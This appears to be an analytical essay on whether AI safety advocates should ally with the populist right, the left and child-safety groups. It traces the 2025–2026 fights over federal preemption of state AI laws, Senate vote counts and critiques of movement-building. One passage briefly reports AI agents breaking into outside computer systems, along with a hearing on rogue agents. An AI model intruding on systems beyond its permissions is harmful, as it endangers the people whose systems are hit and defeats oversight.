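# Should AI safety advocates ally with populists and child-safety groups?

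## How the 2025 fight over state AI laws created the question

AI safety advocates are mainly concerned with large-scale harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and human extinction. In 2025 they opposed a proposal in the US Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws. Other opponents included Steve Bannon, the podcaster and former Trump adviser, the Republican senator Josh Hawley, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, trade unions, evangelical churches and child-safety groups, which campaign to protect minors from harm by social media and chatbots. The proposal failed, and safety advocates have since disagreed about whether to keep to a single-issue alliance, meaning cooperation on one bill or vote without a wider shared programme, or to build a lasting one.

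### Experts, officials and a losing record

In Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Garrison Lovely, a journalist who covers the field, describes the advocates as a small community of researchers, scientists and policy experts with outsized influence. For years they worked mainly through other experts. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a critical account, traces their ideas from arguments among academics and internet users to endorsements by eminent scientists such as Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, popular politics appealed to them less because many feared that if they took up the public's more immediate worries, such as jobs and surveillance, the resulting legislation would leave out extinction risk.

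The approach ran into trouble in California in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required the largest developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that federal policy had until then relied on the industry's own expertise. But large parts of the industry fought even this narrow bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after pressure from companies and prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi. By the following summer, Shakeel Hashim, editor of the newsletter Transformer, was complaining that the AI safety world "keeps losing every single major policy fight".

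Some groups had already begun to work differently. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that presses for AI safeguards, was building coalitions of advocacy groups and state legislators. The chief lobbyist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, was Jason Van Beek. He had spent two decades as a Senate aide and had worked on the 2004 campaign of John Thune, who by 2025 was the Republican majority leader.

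### The proposal

Preemption is federal law overriding state law on the same subject. Congress normally replaces the state rules with a national one, as it did for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994. Both examples come from Lovely's June 2025 report in Obsolete, *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The moratorium was a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, with no federal rule to replace them. Congress had almost never preempted state law without replacing it.

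Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, suggested a moratorium in 2024. He modeled it on a 1998 law that barred state and local taxes on internet transactions, according to the institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies and help China, and that a pause would give Congress time to write one national law. OpenAI, Meta, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had all asked the Trump administration for some form of preemption, though Lovely found that the moratorium went further than many of the industry's main firms had requested. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, opposed it in the *New York Times*, calling it "far too blunt an instrument".

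The proposal split Trump's coalition between the tech right, which is pro-industry and favours deregulation, and the populist right, which is nationalist and opposed to Big Tech. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* puts Elon Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel in the first camp, and Bannon, Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in the second. The two camps had already quarrelled over visas for skilled foreign workers.

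House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package. It would have barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems for ten years (Field, 2025, *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban*). The bill passed the House in May by a single vote. Greene voted for it and admitted two weeks later that she had not known the ban was there.

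The Senate took up the bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget measures pass with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. The Byrd Rule keeps provisions that are not mainly about the budget out of such bills. A ban on state laws plainly was not mainly about the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, made compliance with it a condition for states that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband and AI funds. The Senate parliamentarian accepted this, to general surprise. Van Beek told Lovely that he had "never seen that before" and had not expected to fight the battle so early.

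The link to broadband, however, created new opponents. A state that took the new money and then broke the terms could lose its share of a much larger $42.5 billion broadband fund. Rural, Republican states had the most at stake. Montana's allocation equaled 22 percent of its state budget, compared with 0.3 percent for New York. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), Cruz's tactic "backfired" because opponents quickly spread the warning about the larger fund.

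### Strange bedfellows

Lovely calls the moratorium's opponents "strange bedfellows" in a heading. A political consultant advising them told him that some of the Republicans among them, like Hawley, disliked special treatment for Big Tech, while others cared about states' rights. There were many in the second group outside Washington. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* reports that 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the measure, along with legislators from all 50 states. Many had state laws to defend. Texas state senator Angela Paxton told Woolf that she first thought of the child-protection law her legislature had just passed and could not revisit for two years.

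Many conservatives already distrusted Big Tech because they still resented how social media companies had handled speech during the pandemic and around elections, as Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) explains. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, expressed that resentment in a slogan, calling the moratorium an "AI amnesty".

The most concrete objections concerned children and artists. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who has sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would be a licence to sell dangerous products. Child-safety groups campaigned alongside her and other bereaved parents. Artists' objections concerned laws like Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices and likenesses. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee took up both causes and became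 the moratorium's loudest Republican critic.

Catastrophic risk was a minor theme. Greene wrote that she would not vote for "skynet and the rise of the machines", but her complaint in the same sentence was about federalism. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) reported that Bannon had been talking on his podcast about the "four horsemen of the apocalypse" who run AI companies. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who worries mainly about extinction, concluded in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that the opposition that defeated the measure had "essentially nothing to do" with his own fears. He supposed that such fears had some influence in the background, though hardly anyone had voiced them.

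### The compromise and its collapse

On Sunday 29 June 2025 Cruz and Blackburn announced a deal. The ban would last five years instead of ten, and it would spare state laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Blackburn agreed partly because she thought it would help her Kids Online Safety Act through Cruz's committee, according to a Politico report that Hashim cites in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*

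The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That night the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, published an analysis suggesting that this condition could undo the protections Blackburn had bargained for, and on Monday advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee similarly warned that companies would challenge nearly every child-safety or privacy law in court.

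A second campaign began the same morning, as Nguyen recounts in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. At 8 a.m. Davis phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of his show, *War Room*. The two spent the day urging viewers to call their senators; Davis later said this produced 9,000 contacts from 3,000 people. Bannon spoke to Blackburn and promised her his audience's support if she abandoned the deal. Around 6 p.m. he announced that she had. Two hours later she confirmed it, and by 9 p.m. she had filed an amendment with the Democrat Maria Cantwell to strike the whole provision. Supporters of the ban hoped that Trump would rescue it with a public statement at 1 a.m., but he made none. The Senate adopted Blackburn's amendment by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 a.m. on Tuesday 1 July, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025).

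### Who or what defeated it

Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists told Nguyen that the result was entirely the work of Bannon and Davis. Van Beek agreed that events had gone "basically" as the pair described them, and his account carries some weight because his own institute had lobbied for the same outcome and might have claimed the credit. But much of the detail comes from Bannon and Davis themselves, and Blackburn's office denies that Bannon talked her out of the deal. Davis's more important contribution may have been at the White House, where he pressed Trump and his staff to stay out of the fight. Cruz says Trump had privately called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Saying so publicly could well have kept Republicans behind it, though nobody outside the White House can say whether Davis was the reason Trump stayed silent.

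Blackburn gave a different reason. She said there were "problems with the language", and IAPP's *A view from DC* traces her reversal to a letter from 130 organisations about the "undue or disproportionate burden" clause, which Cruz would not remove. This suggests that organised advocacy influenced her. In MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, Americans for Responsible Innovation says it helped build a coalition of about that size and another of 260 state legislators, and gathered 25,000 petition signatures. The pro-democracy group Issue One says it mobilised 60,000 people. The legal analysis of the clause is better evidence than petition totals, which prove little about a senator's motives, because the deal broke down over that clause. Still, the analysis and Bannon's call both reached Blackburn within about a day, and no account convincingly separates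 their effects. She may have needed both a reason to abandon the deal and an assurance that doing so was safe.

The Markup rightly notes that a small Republican rebellion was enough to stop the ban only because every Democrat was voting against it. The industry was partly responsible for that unity. Pelosi and other national Democrats had helped defeat SB 1047, but it was hard for any of them to defend a ban that was in Trump's signature bill and had Cruz as its public face. The consultant who spoke to Lovely thought the companies had not foreseen this.

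The breadth of the proposal underlies all of these. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that the idea "tanked" partly because it threatened so many laws that voters cared about. Hashim thinks a moratorium confined to rules like SB 1047, aimed only at extreme risks, would have passed, and he calls the result a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety. His claim can't be tested, and some Republicans would have objected to any federal ban on state laws. But Blackburn's conduct supports it. She accepted five years without state rules on catastrophic risk for as long as she believed that children and musicians were protected. *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win* (Blackburn, 2025) says she opposed the ban to protect "children, creators, and conservatives", and does not give catastrophic risk as a reason.

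### Why 99–1 misleads

The Republican votes for the amendment are poor evidence of populist strength, though Nguyen reads them that way. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, gave another explanation, which Mowshowitz reprinted and accepted. Chilson said that after Blackburn's reversal threw the party into confusion, Republican leaders wanted to reunite it before the final vote on the whole bill, and they aimed for 100–0 so that nobody would mistake the tally for the real count. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was at odds with his party over the wider bill, voted no. Cruz voted to strike his own provision, having conceded that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" (The Hill, quoted in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*).

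Senators did not want their names on the losing side of an unpopular measure. Chilson called the outcome "a really close win" for the opponents. He had lost and had some interest in making the loss look narrow, but the moratorium did appear to have the votes on Monday morning. The opponents had shown that they could win over a handful of Republicans at the right moment.

In an update to his Obsolete report, Lovely agreed with one of the idea's originators that the defeat was "a major turning point in U.S. technology policy". He did not advise AI safety advocates to make the alliance permanent, either there or in *Help me launch Obsolete*, the 2026 post announcing his book on the AI industry. In the post, he argues that those in charge will do what is needed only if enough people demand it, and he is encouraged by the Nuclear Freeze movement of the 1980s, but he does not say whom advocates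 should work with.

### The second attempt

Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised within days to keep working for preemption. In November 2025 its supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Trump, who had been silent in July, now backed them openly. He also threatened to sue states that passed AI laws and cut off their federal funds, as UnHerd (2025) reported.

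The old opponents regrouped, and in early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defence bill was not the "best place" for the measure. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition of child-safety groups, Bannon's wing of the right, AI safety advocates and the Sanders left, which had "held strong". The coalition did hold, but Senate rules also helped it this time, because outside reconciliation a moratorium needed Democratic votes to overcome a filibuster. The Institute for Law & AI put the number at seven and had thought from the start that the attempt was unlikely to succeed.

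Trump then tried to get the same result without Congress, with an executive order in December 2025. An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal state laws. By March 2026, with midterm elections approaching and voters restless about technology companies, he had moved somewhat towards the critics. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes him as accepting some regulation "in a populist tone", with gestures towards child safety and electricity prices, while still aiming for American dominance in AI.

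## Allies on the right, on the left, or both

The coalition blocked preemption twice without its members having to agree on an alternative. AI safety advocates also want new laws, such as mandatory testing of frontier AI, and to pass them they need partners who will vote for a bill. Some advocates look for these partners on the populist right and some on the left, while others would work with both sides on a single demand.

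### The populist right

The argument for courting the populist right starts with the fact that Republicans controlled the presidency and both houses of Congress in 2025. Most people in AI safety leaned left and, in Geoffrey Miller's view, ignored potential allies on the right. Miller, a conservative psychology professor at the University of New Mexico who has followed AI for decades, spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. JD Vance had built much of his reputation at the conference before entering the Senate, and about 1,200 people registered that year, including many Trump administration staff. Miller thought conservatives with influence in Washington were the best people to take on the investors and officials who were urging Trump to speed up AI.

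Miller adapted the safety argument to his audience. He said superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than all of humanity, would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He spoke only briefly about extinction, because many listeners find it speculative or remote, and spent most of the speech on what would follow if the industry's best case came true. In that case, he said, AI tutors would teach children the values of Bay Area developers, and permanent unemployment would leave every family dependent on the state. Miller wanted a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, backed by regulation, treaties and moral stigma. To the objection that China would build it anyway, he replied that the two countries were racing off a cliff, and that once both understood this, neither would gain by cheating.

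Senator Hawley raised different concerns at the same conference. *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (Senator Hawley's office, 2025) quotes his attack on transhumanism, the ambition to overcome human limits through technology, which he called incompatible with a republic founded on the worth of the common man. He also cited one chief executive's prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. He said protecting children should be the "lodestar" for regulation and suggested age checks for chatbots, which he later put into a bill called the GUARD Act. None of the passages his office selected concerns loss of control.

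This is less of a drawback for advocates than it seems. People who object to AI on religious grounds, or because it threatens their livelihood, will keep objecting whatever they think the odds of extinction are. Some of them also reject the industry's best argument in Washington, the need to beat China. Michael Toscano, who directs a technology programme for conservative family advocates, told the conference that beating China was a barren reason to give up a happier future for one's grandchildren. He proposed working with trade unions. A month later Bannon joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in signing a public statement against building superintelligence unless it could be made safe (Wright and Fenster, 2025, *The Intra-MAGA fight over AI*).

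The conference set off a long argument on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety advocates write. One commenter thought the movement was too loyal to Trump to be a dependable partner. It had "a single point of failure", since many of these allies would leave if he decided that AI was good. The commenter also suspected that much of the hostility was about chatbots with liberal opinions, and that a company could end it by releasing a conservative one. In the same discussion, Miller asked how many Trump supporters the commenter had talked to about AI. The question was fair, but Miller's own views are poor evidence of what those supporters think, because he belonged to the AI safety community long before he addressed the conference.

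Later events support part of the commenter's case. Wright and Fenster point to a June 2025 Pew poll in which Republican voters had become less concerned about AI after Trump embraced the industry, although both writers found it notable that his optimism had not spread further. Bannon and Hawley resisted Trump's influence more than the voters did. On 14 September 2026 Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and the next day Bannon demanded tougher restrictions on stage in Washington. Hawley was still contradicting the White House at the end of the month, though most of his Republican colleagues did not follow him.

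### The left

Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion asked what the two sides would be allied on. In this commenter's reading, national conservatives want to limit the use of AI to protect jobs and families, which does little to make the technology itself safer. Their complaints about the arms race with China and about Silicon Valley's power do bear on safety, but those complaints already had support in both parties, and more of it among Democrats. The commenter concluded that national conservatives would be useful only as "tie-breakers" and were worth working with only on single-issue campaigns, like the one against the moratorium.

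The same commenter thought that groups concerned with algorithmic fairness, which want to prevent discrimination by automated systems, shared more of AI safety advocates' goals than nationalists did. These groups could support technical safety research and policies for a future in which AI has taken away most people's economic bargaining power. The commenter doubted that nationalists would help with international control of computing power, since some of them want the United States to leave the United Nations.

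A third participant replied that none of these programmes mattered much compared with not building human-level AI at all, and that anyone who wanted to stop it, for whatever reason, was an acceptable ally. The disagreement comes down to what advocates are asking for. An ally's motives hardly matter if the goal is a simple halt, but testing regimes, liability rules and treaties take years of detailed drafting, so it helps a great deal if the partner wants roughly the same institutions.

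Garrison Lovely makes the case for AI safety to the left in *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*, an interview with the left-wing magazine Current Affairs. His argument is mostly about incentives. Safety work takes money and time, so a company in a race has a reason to skimp on it. OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on the control of superintelligent systems, then disbanded the team after a year, reportedly without providing the full amount. The industry's other promises were voluntary and carried no penalties. Lovely wants legal protection for employees who report dangers, and domestic rules that lead up to an agreement with China. He also stresses that these companies are openly trying to replace most human labour. A trade unionist can accept nearly all of this without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

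Many on the left do not believe in the danger, and suspect that executives talk about it to advertise their products. Lovely grants that this is partly true, but observes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has spoken less about such dangers as he has come closer to power and profit, which is odd if the talk was only marketing. Lovely also thinks the deeper cause of the danger is competition between countries as well as companies. A purely anti-corporate argument will therefore persuade left-wing allies of only part of the case.

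Labour also has its own priorities, as recent bills in California show. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists the AI bills that Governor Newsom signed or vetoed in his last month of signing legislation. He signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which bars employers from letting AI alone decide whom to discipline or dismiss, and vetoed several other bills that labour had backed, including one to restrict the replacement of mental health workers. These bills regulate how employers use AI rather than the companies that develop it, so the complaint about national conservatives applies to unions as well. Newsom also signed a law creating a framework for certifying independent AI evaluators, which is much closer to what safety advocates want. That law is evidence that a Democratic government will pass such measures, but not that unions will campaign for them.

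### One demand from both sides

The Future of Life Institute sought allies on both the right and the left on 15 September 2026, when it brought Sanders and Bannon to the same stage in Washington for its Pro-Human Assembly. Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that the two agreed about the power of the technology companies and the need for human control. Sanders called regulation of AI "as American as apple pie", and Bannon said that citizens would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

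Sanders and Bannon disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted first to cut China off from American chips and technology, and then to turn to domestic regulation. In *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, a report for NPR, Javaid and Huo (2026) concluded that the two men's proposals "are far apart".

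The distance between those who want a treaty with China and those who want an embargo matters most to advocates of an international pause, which needs Chinese consent. A technological quarantine would probably make that consent harder to get. But both groups can vote to make American companies submit their models for testing without changing their other positions. Supporting a domestic rule like this is the best version of working with both sides, and it succeeds if they can agree on the text of a law and pass it.

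### Blocking bills and passing them

Allies on the right and left can support the same bill. Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal sponsor the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems and assess the risk of "adverse AI incidents". According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the term includes loss of control, a foreign adversary turning a system into a weapon, and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. The definition therefore covers concerns held by safety advocates, China hawks and trade unions.

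In September 2026, however, the sponsors were still asking congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The timing was unusually favorable, because AI agents had been breaking into outside computer systems, and several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly that the technology threatened human existence. But Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had indicated that the House would not act before the election, and CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reports that some House Democrats wanted him to postpone the recess until it did.

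Two other safety bills failed on the Senate floor that month after their sponsors asked for unanimous consent, which avoids a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, sought consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a means of shutting down any advanced model sold in the United States. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. He thought the requirement was so open-ended that it might reach search engines and medical software, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He offered a bipartisan study committee instead, which Kennedy refused as another delay. On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, and Ted Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026),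 in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

One senator's objection doesn't show how the other 99 would have voted, but who objected is still informative. Cruz had written the moratorium, so his resistance was unsurprising. The day after he stopped Warner, he also blocked a bill from his old opponent Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Paul, however, had opposed the moratorium in 2025. Because he dislikes federal power, he sided with the advocates against overruling the states but opposed them on regulating companies. A senator's opposition to preemption is therefore a poor predictor of support for a safety law.

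Hawley did not object to either bill. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's, Hawley announced his own bill, which would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The next day he chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents, with witnesses from several AI safety organisations. Roll Call reported that he was at odds with much of his party. Two of the Republicans on his panel, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed the need to keep up with China. A third, Ashley Moody, asked about fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. Democrats on the panel wanted mandatory standards. By then Hawley had given the advocates a platform and a serious bill with a Democratic co-sponsor, but he had not brought them many Republican votes.

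The bill with the best prospects came from the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune, the majority leader, and the populists were not involved. Sources thought it was the only measure that stood a chance before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). The draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). It would also have overridden state AI laws. By the end of September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said the committee could not take the bill up until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

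That draft would strain a lasting alliance with the populists. It offered stronger federal powers over dangerous models than Hawley's testing programme, in exchange for the preemption that Bannon and the child-safety groups had twice fought to stop. Advocates who worried only about catastrophe might accept that trade, but those who had promised to stand with the populists against preemption would have to break their promise to do so.

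Every effort failed before the election, including those led by Democrats and by the Republican leadership, so the populists' record in 2026 is no worse than anyone else's. Trump was an obstacle to all of them. On the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed an accord on voluntary safeguards, which he called "morally binding".

### AI and the midterm elections

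In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Raw Story's *Red-state revolt hands Democrats the Senate and full control of Congress* (2026) reported on election night that they had overturned a 53–47 Republican majority in the Senate. Two weeks later, a result in Alaska brought them to 56 seats, according to Outside the Beltway's *Democrats Win 56 Senate Seats* (2026).

There is little sign that AI decided the Democrats' Senate win. PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributes the win to frustration with Trump. A month earlier, an AP-NORC poll had found that only 17 percent of adults approved of his handling of the cost of living, which would be enough to explain a heavy defeat in most years. Many voters were worried about AI, but such worry can be widespread without changing many votes. In September, The Express Tribune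 reported a poll in which a majority of Americans saw a risk that AI could destroy humanity.

An exit poll could not settle the question either. Pollsters usually ask voters to choose their most important issue from a short list. A voter who chose AI might have meant jobs, electricity bills, children's chatbots or extinction, and each points to a different ally. A voter who chose prices might still want strict AI laws. People also tend to adopt their party's opinions, so a strong link between fear of AI and a Democratic vote would not show which caused the other. Exit polls also don't measure what happened before the ballot was printed. In September Sanders was already asking AI executives to stop funding political committees that targeted candidates in favour of "serious guardrails".

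### Counting the votes

The new Senate changes how useful each ally is. The figures below assume that all 100 senators vote and that the Democrats and the independents who sit with them vote the same way.

| Task in the Senate | Votes needed | Republicans needed in 2025, with 47 Democrats | Republicans needed from January 2027, with 56 Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amend a budget bill | 51 | 4 | 0 |
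| End a filibuster on an ordinary bill | 60 | 13 | 4 |
| Override a presidential veto | 67 | 20 | 11 |

In 2025 the commenter's word "tie-breakers" was almost literally accurate. The moratorium was in a budget bill, so four Republicans were enough to remove it, and IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* counts four who had opposed it publicly from the start. But a safety law would have needed 13 Republicans, more than a few tie-breakers. The 99–1 vote against the moratorium isn't evidence that 13 would have supported such a law, because the vote was a show of party unity.

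From January 2027, four Republican votes will be enough for the Senate's 56 Democrats to overcome a filibuster and pass an ordinary bill. A few "tie-breakers" can therefore decide whether a bill becomes law, although the commenter used that term to argue against investing in national conservatives. National conservatives have become less necessary for defence, because 56 Democrats can strike a moratorium from a budget bill without Republican votes if they stay united.

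Two things weaken this as an argument for allying with the populist right. First, the four Republicans need not be populists, since Kennedy has a safety bill of his own and Cruz and Thune have negotiated over another. Second, the Democrats may not all vote together, and each one who defects raises the number of Republicans needed by one. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found that Democrats generally favour heavier regulation than Republicans do, but that both parties disagree internally. Wright and Fenster add that Democratic candidates have Silicon Valley donors too.

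The larger difficulty is Trump's veto. He remains president until January 2029, and overriding him would take two-thirds of the House and 11 of the 44 remaining Republican senators. If he is determined to refuse a safety law, advocates in 2027 would therefore need to win over a quarter of Senate Republicans, about the same share they needed to pass an ordinary bill in 2025 (13 of 53). Hawley could not win over most of the Republicans on his own panel, so getting 11 in the full Senate looks difficult.

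A strategy built on the left alone can thus bring a bill close to passing Congress, and with four Republicans it can pass one. The bill would then need Trump's signature, so the populists may matter more for their access to him than for their votes in the Senate. In 2025 Mike Davis pressed the White House to stay out of the fight over the moratorium, and Trump did stay out. Persuading him to sign a law would be much harder. Bannon appeared with Sanders the day after the "hoax" post, and four days later Trump still promised that his administration would do nothing to hinder the industry's growth.

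## The credibility objection: astroturfing, capture and guilt by association

An ally who brings votes can still do damage. Anton Leicht, who writes a newsletter on the politics of AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that AI safety advocates should not try to organise public worry about AI into a popular movement. He was addressing funders and organisations that had started to do so. The protest group PauseAI was growing, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Leicht took its title as an early sign of how blunt the movement's message would be.

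### Leicht's argument

Leicht doubts that anyone can build a mass movement on the technical case for loss of control, which he considers too complicated. Organisers would have to draw on people's existing feelings about jobs, the environment, inequality and technology companies. Most of the trouble he predicts comes from mixing these concerns with AI safety.

Members of a movement commit themselves to specific demands and tend to treat a change as a betrayal, but useful AI policy has to change as the technology does. Leicht's examples of such demands are a pause at the level of GPT-4 and rules triggered by a fixed amount of computation in training. A movement built around either would have been stuck with an unworkable demand by 2025. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can count the deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction.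 An apparent victory, such as a company keeping its best model for internal use instead of releasing it, might even make matters worse.

If a coalition's leaders cannot explain what members should ask for next, its demands will come from more popular causes. This is capture, in which a coalition's other aims displace the one it was built for. Leicht thinks politicians would have little reason to resist, because a crowd that wants "AI regulation" will reward them for almost any AI law, including useless ones.

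Leicht's third worry is astroturfing, the presentation of a funded campaign as a spontaneous one. He thinks Bannon's and Blackburn's opposition to the moratorium worked because policymakers believed it expressed real anger. If safety groups had spent the previous months organising the populist right, the moratorium's supporters could have traced the calls to donors and dismissed them. In his account, politicians care little about the votes of 5,000 activists but see the activists as a sign of a much larger public mood, and activists recruited by a donor are a poor sign of that mood.

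The moratorium is a weaker example than he suggests. The 99 votes were not proof of popular pressure, though he treats them as such, and Bannon and Davis had asked for the calls. But Bannon had gathered his audience over years for other purposes, and nobody could plausibly say that an AI safety donor had bought it. The example therefore supports the narrower claim that it matters whose audience is calling.

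Finally, Leicht expects experts to suffer for their allies' excesses. Few people follow the expert debate, so most will judge AI safety by its most visible activists. He recalls how much the field was hurt by its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor convicted of fraud, and thinks protests would attract far more coverage than that association did. Shared donors would make it easy to link the experts to the activists.

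### The replies

John Sherman, who makes videos about AI risk for a general audience, replied in the comments under the essay. He said politicians would do nothing without a mass movement, that people believe their neighbours more than experts, and that leaving the matter to a small group in San Francisco had been "ridiculously ineffective". Leicht answered that he didn't object to people joining in, only to anyone strategically building a movement, which he said would be unnecessary if the public was as ready as Sherman thought.

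That is too quick, because real anger also needs organisers and money to reach a legislator. The record also supports Sherman's complaint about the experts, because they had lost the fight over SB 1047 and had few victories since. But their failure doesn't show that a movement would do better, and the bills that populists supported in 2026 stalled along with the rest.

Other defenders of a movement told Leicht that public support matters at elections no matter who organised it. He replied with his point about the 5,000 activists, which overlooks opinion polls. A senator can gauge the public mood from a poll, and an astroturfing charge does nothing to discredit it. But polls are bad at measuring how strongly people feel, and Leicht's point does hold for the calls and rallies that are meant to show this.

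Another risk is that someone else will organise the anger if safety advocates don't, as with opposition to data centres. *Fake MAGA?*, an article by Berrien in the conservative Daily Wire, cites the outlet's own investigation, which accuses Democratic operatives of steering a group called Say NO to Data Centers to turn local frustration into votes for the left. Whether or not that is true, several political camps are competing for the same angry residents.

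Another commenter disputed Leicht's description of the Leave campaign as a coalition held together by one demand and unable to move on to another. The commenter pointed out that much of it had reassembled within a decade, under the same leader, to complain that elites had thwarted Brexit. The commenter added that this strengthened Leicht's conclusion, since goals that keep expanding seldom produce good policy.

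### Humans First

Within months, people from an AI safety organisation had built a group much like the kind Leicht had warned against. In 2025, Joe Allen, who covered transhumanism for Bannon's *War Room*, met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, two leaders of the Center for AI Safety. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen says they discussed creating Humans First that summer. He did not share their belief that AI would lead to collective ruin, but he thought their warnings could be the basis of a social movement.

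Humans First began as a cross-party group and held nine town halls in March 2026. At one in a Manhattan church, a Spitfire News reporter found more than fifty people, most of them apparently liberal. The three organisers who spoke had backgrounds on the left, while Allen sat in a back corner. The organisers asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from eleven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In Florida, by contrast, the group's delegation to demand a vote on Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill was led by Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who had helped organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

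A month after the Manhattan meeting, Humans First relaunched as an organisation of "grassroots conservatives" led by Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner, in *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), that the cross-party version had been a great idea in theory but left and right "operate in completely different ways".

On 18 May the group published a letter to Trump from more than 60 of his supporters, including Bannon. According to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*, they asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier AI before its release, and compared the risks to those of nuclear systems and aviation. Most signers were pastors and regional activists. But The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Geoffrey Miller, so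 the letter was partly the work of AI safety advocates speaking as conservatives.

The group's later record on capture is mixed. The letter made a demand that many safety advocates share. A month later, Humans First announced protests against data centres in at least 13 places. *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (Axios, 2026) reports that the website for the rallies listed secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise. Kremer did mention "the dangerous AI systems being built within them", and fewer data centres could slow AI development. In October the group issued an "America First AI Policy" platform. Gold's (2026) headline, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, names two of its proposals. Export controls have supporters among safety advocates, while visa restrictions come from an older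 dispute between the populist right and the tech right.

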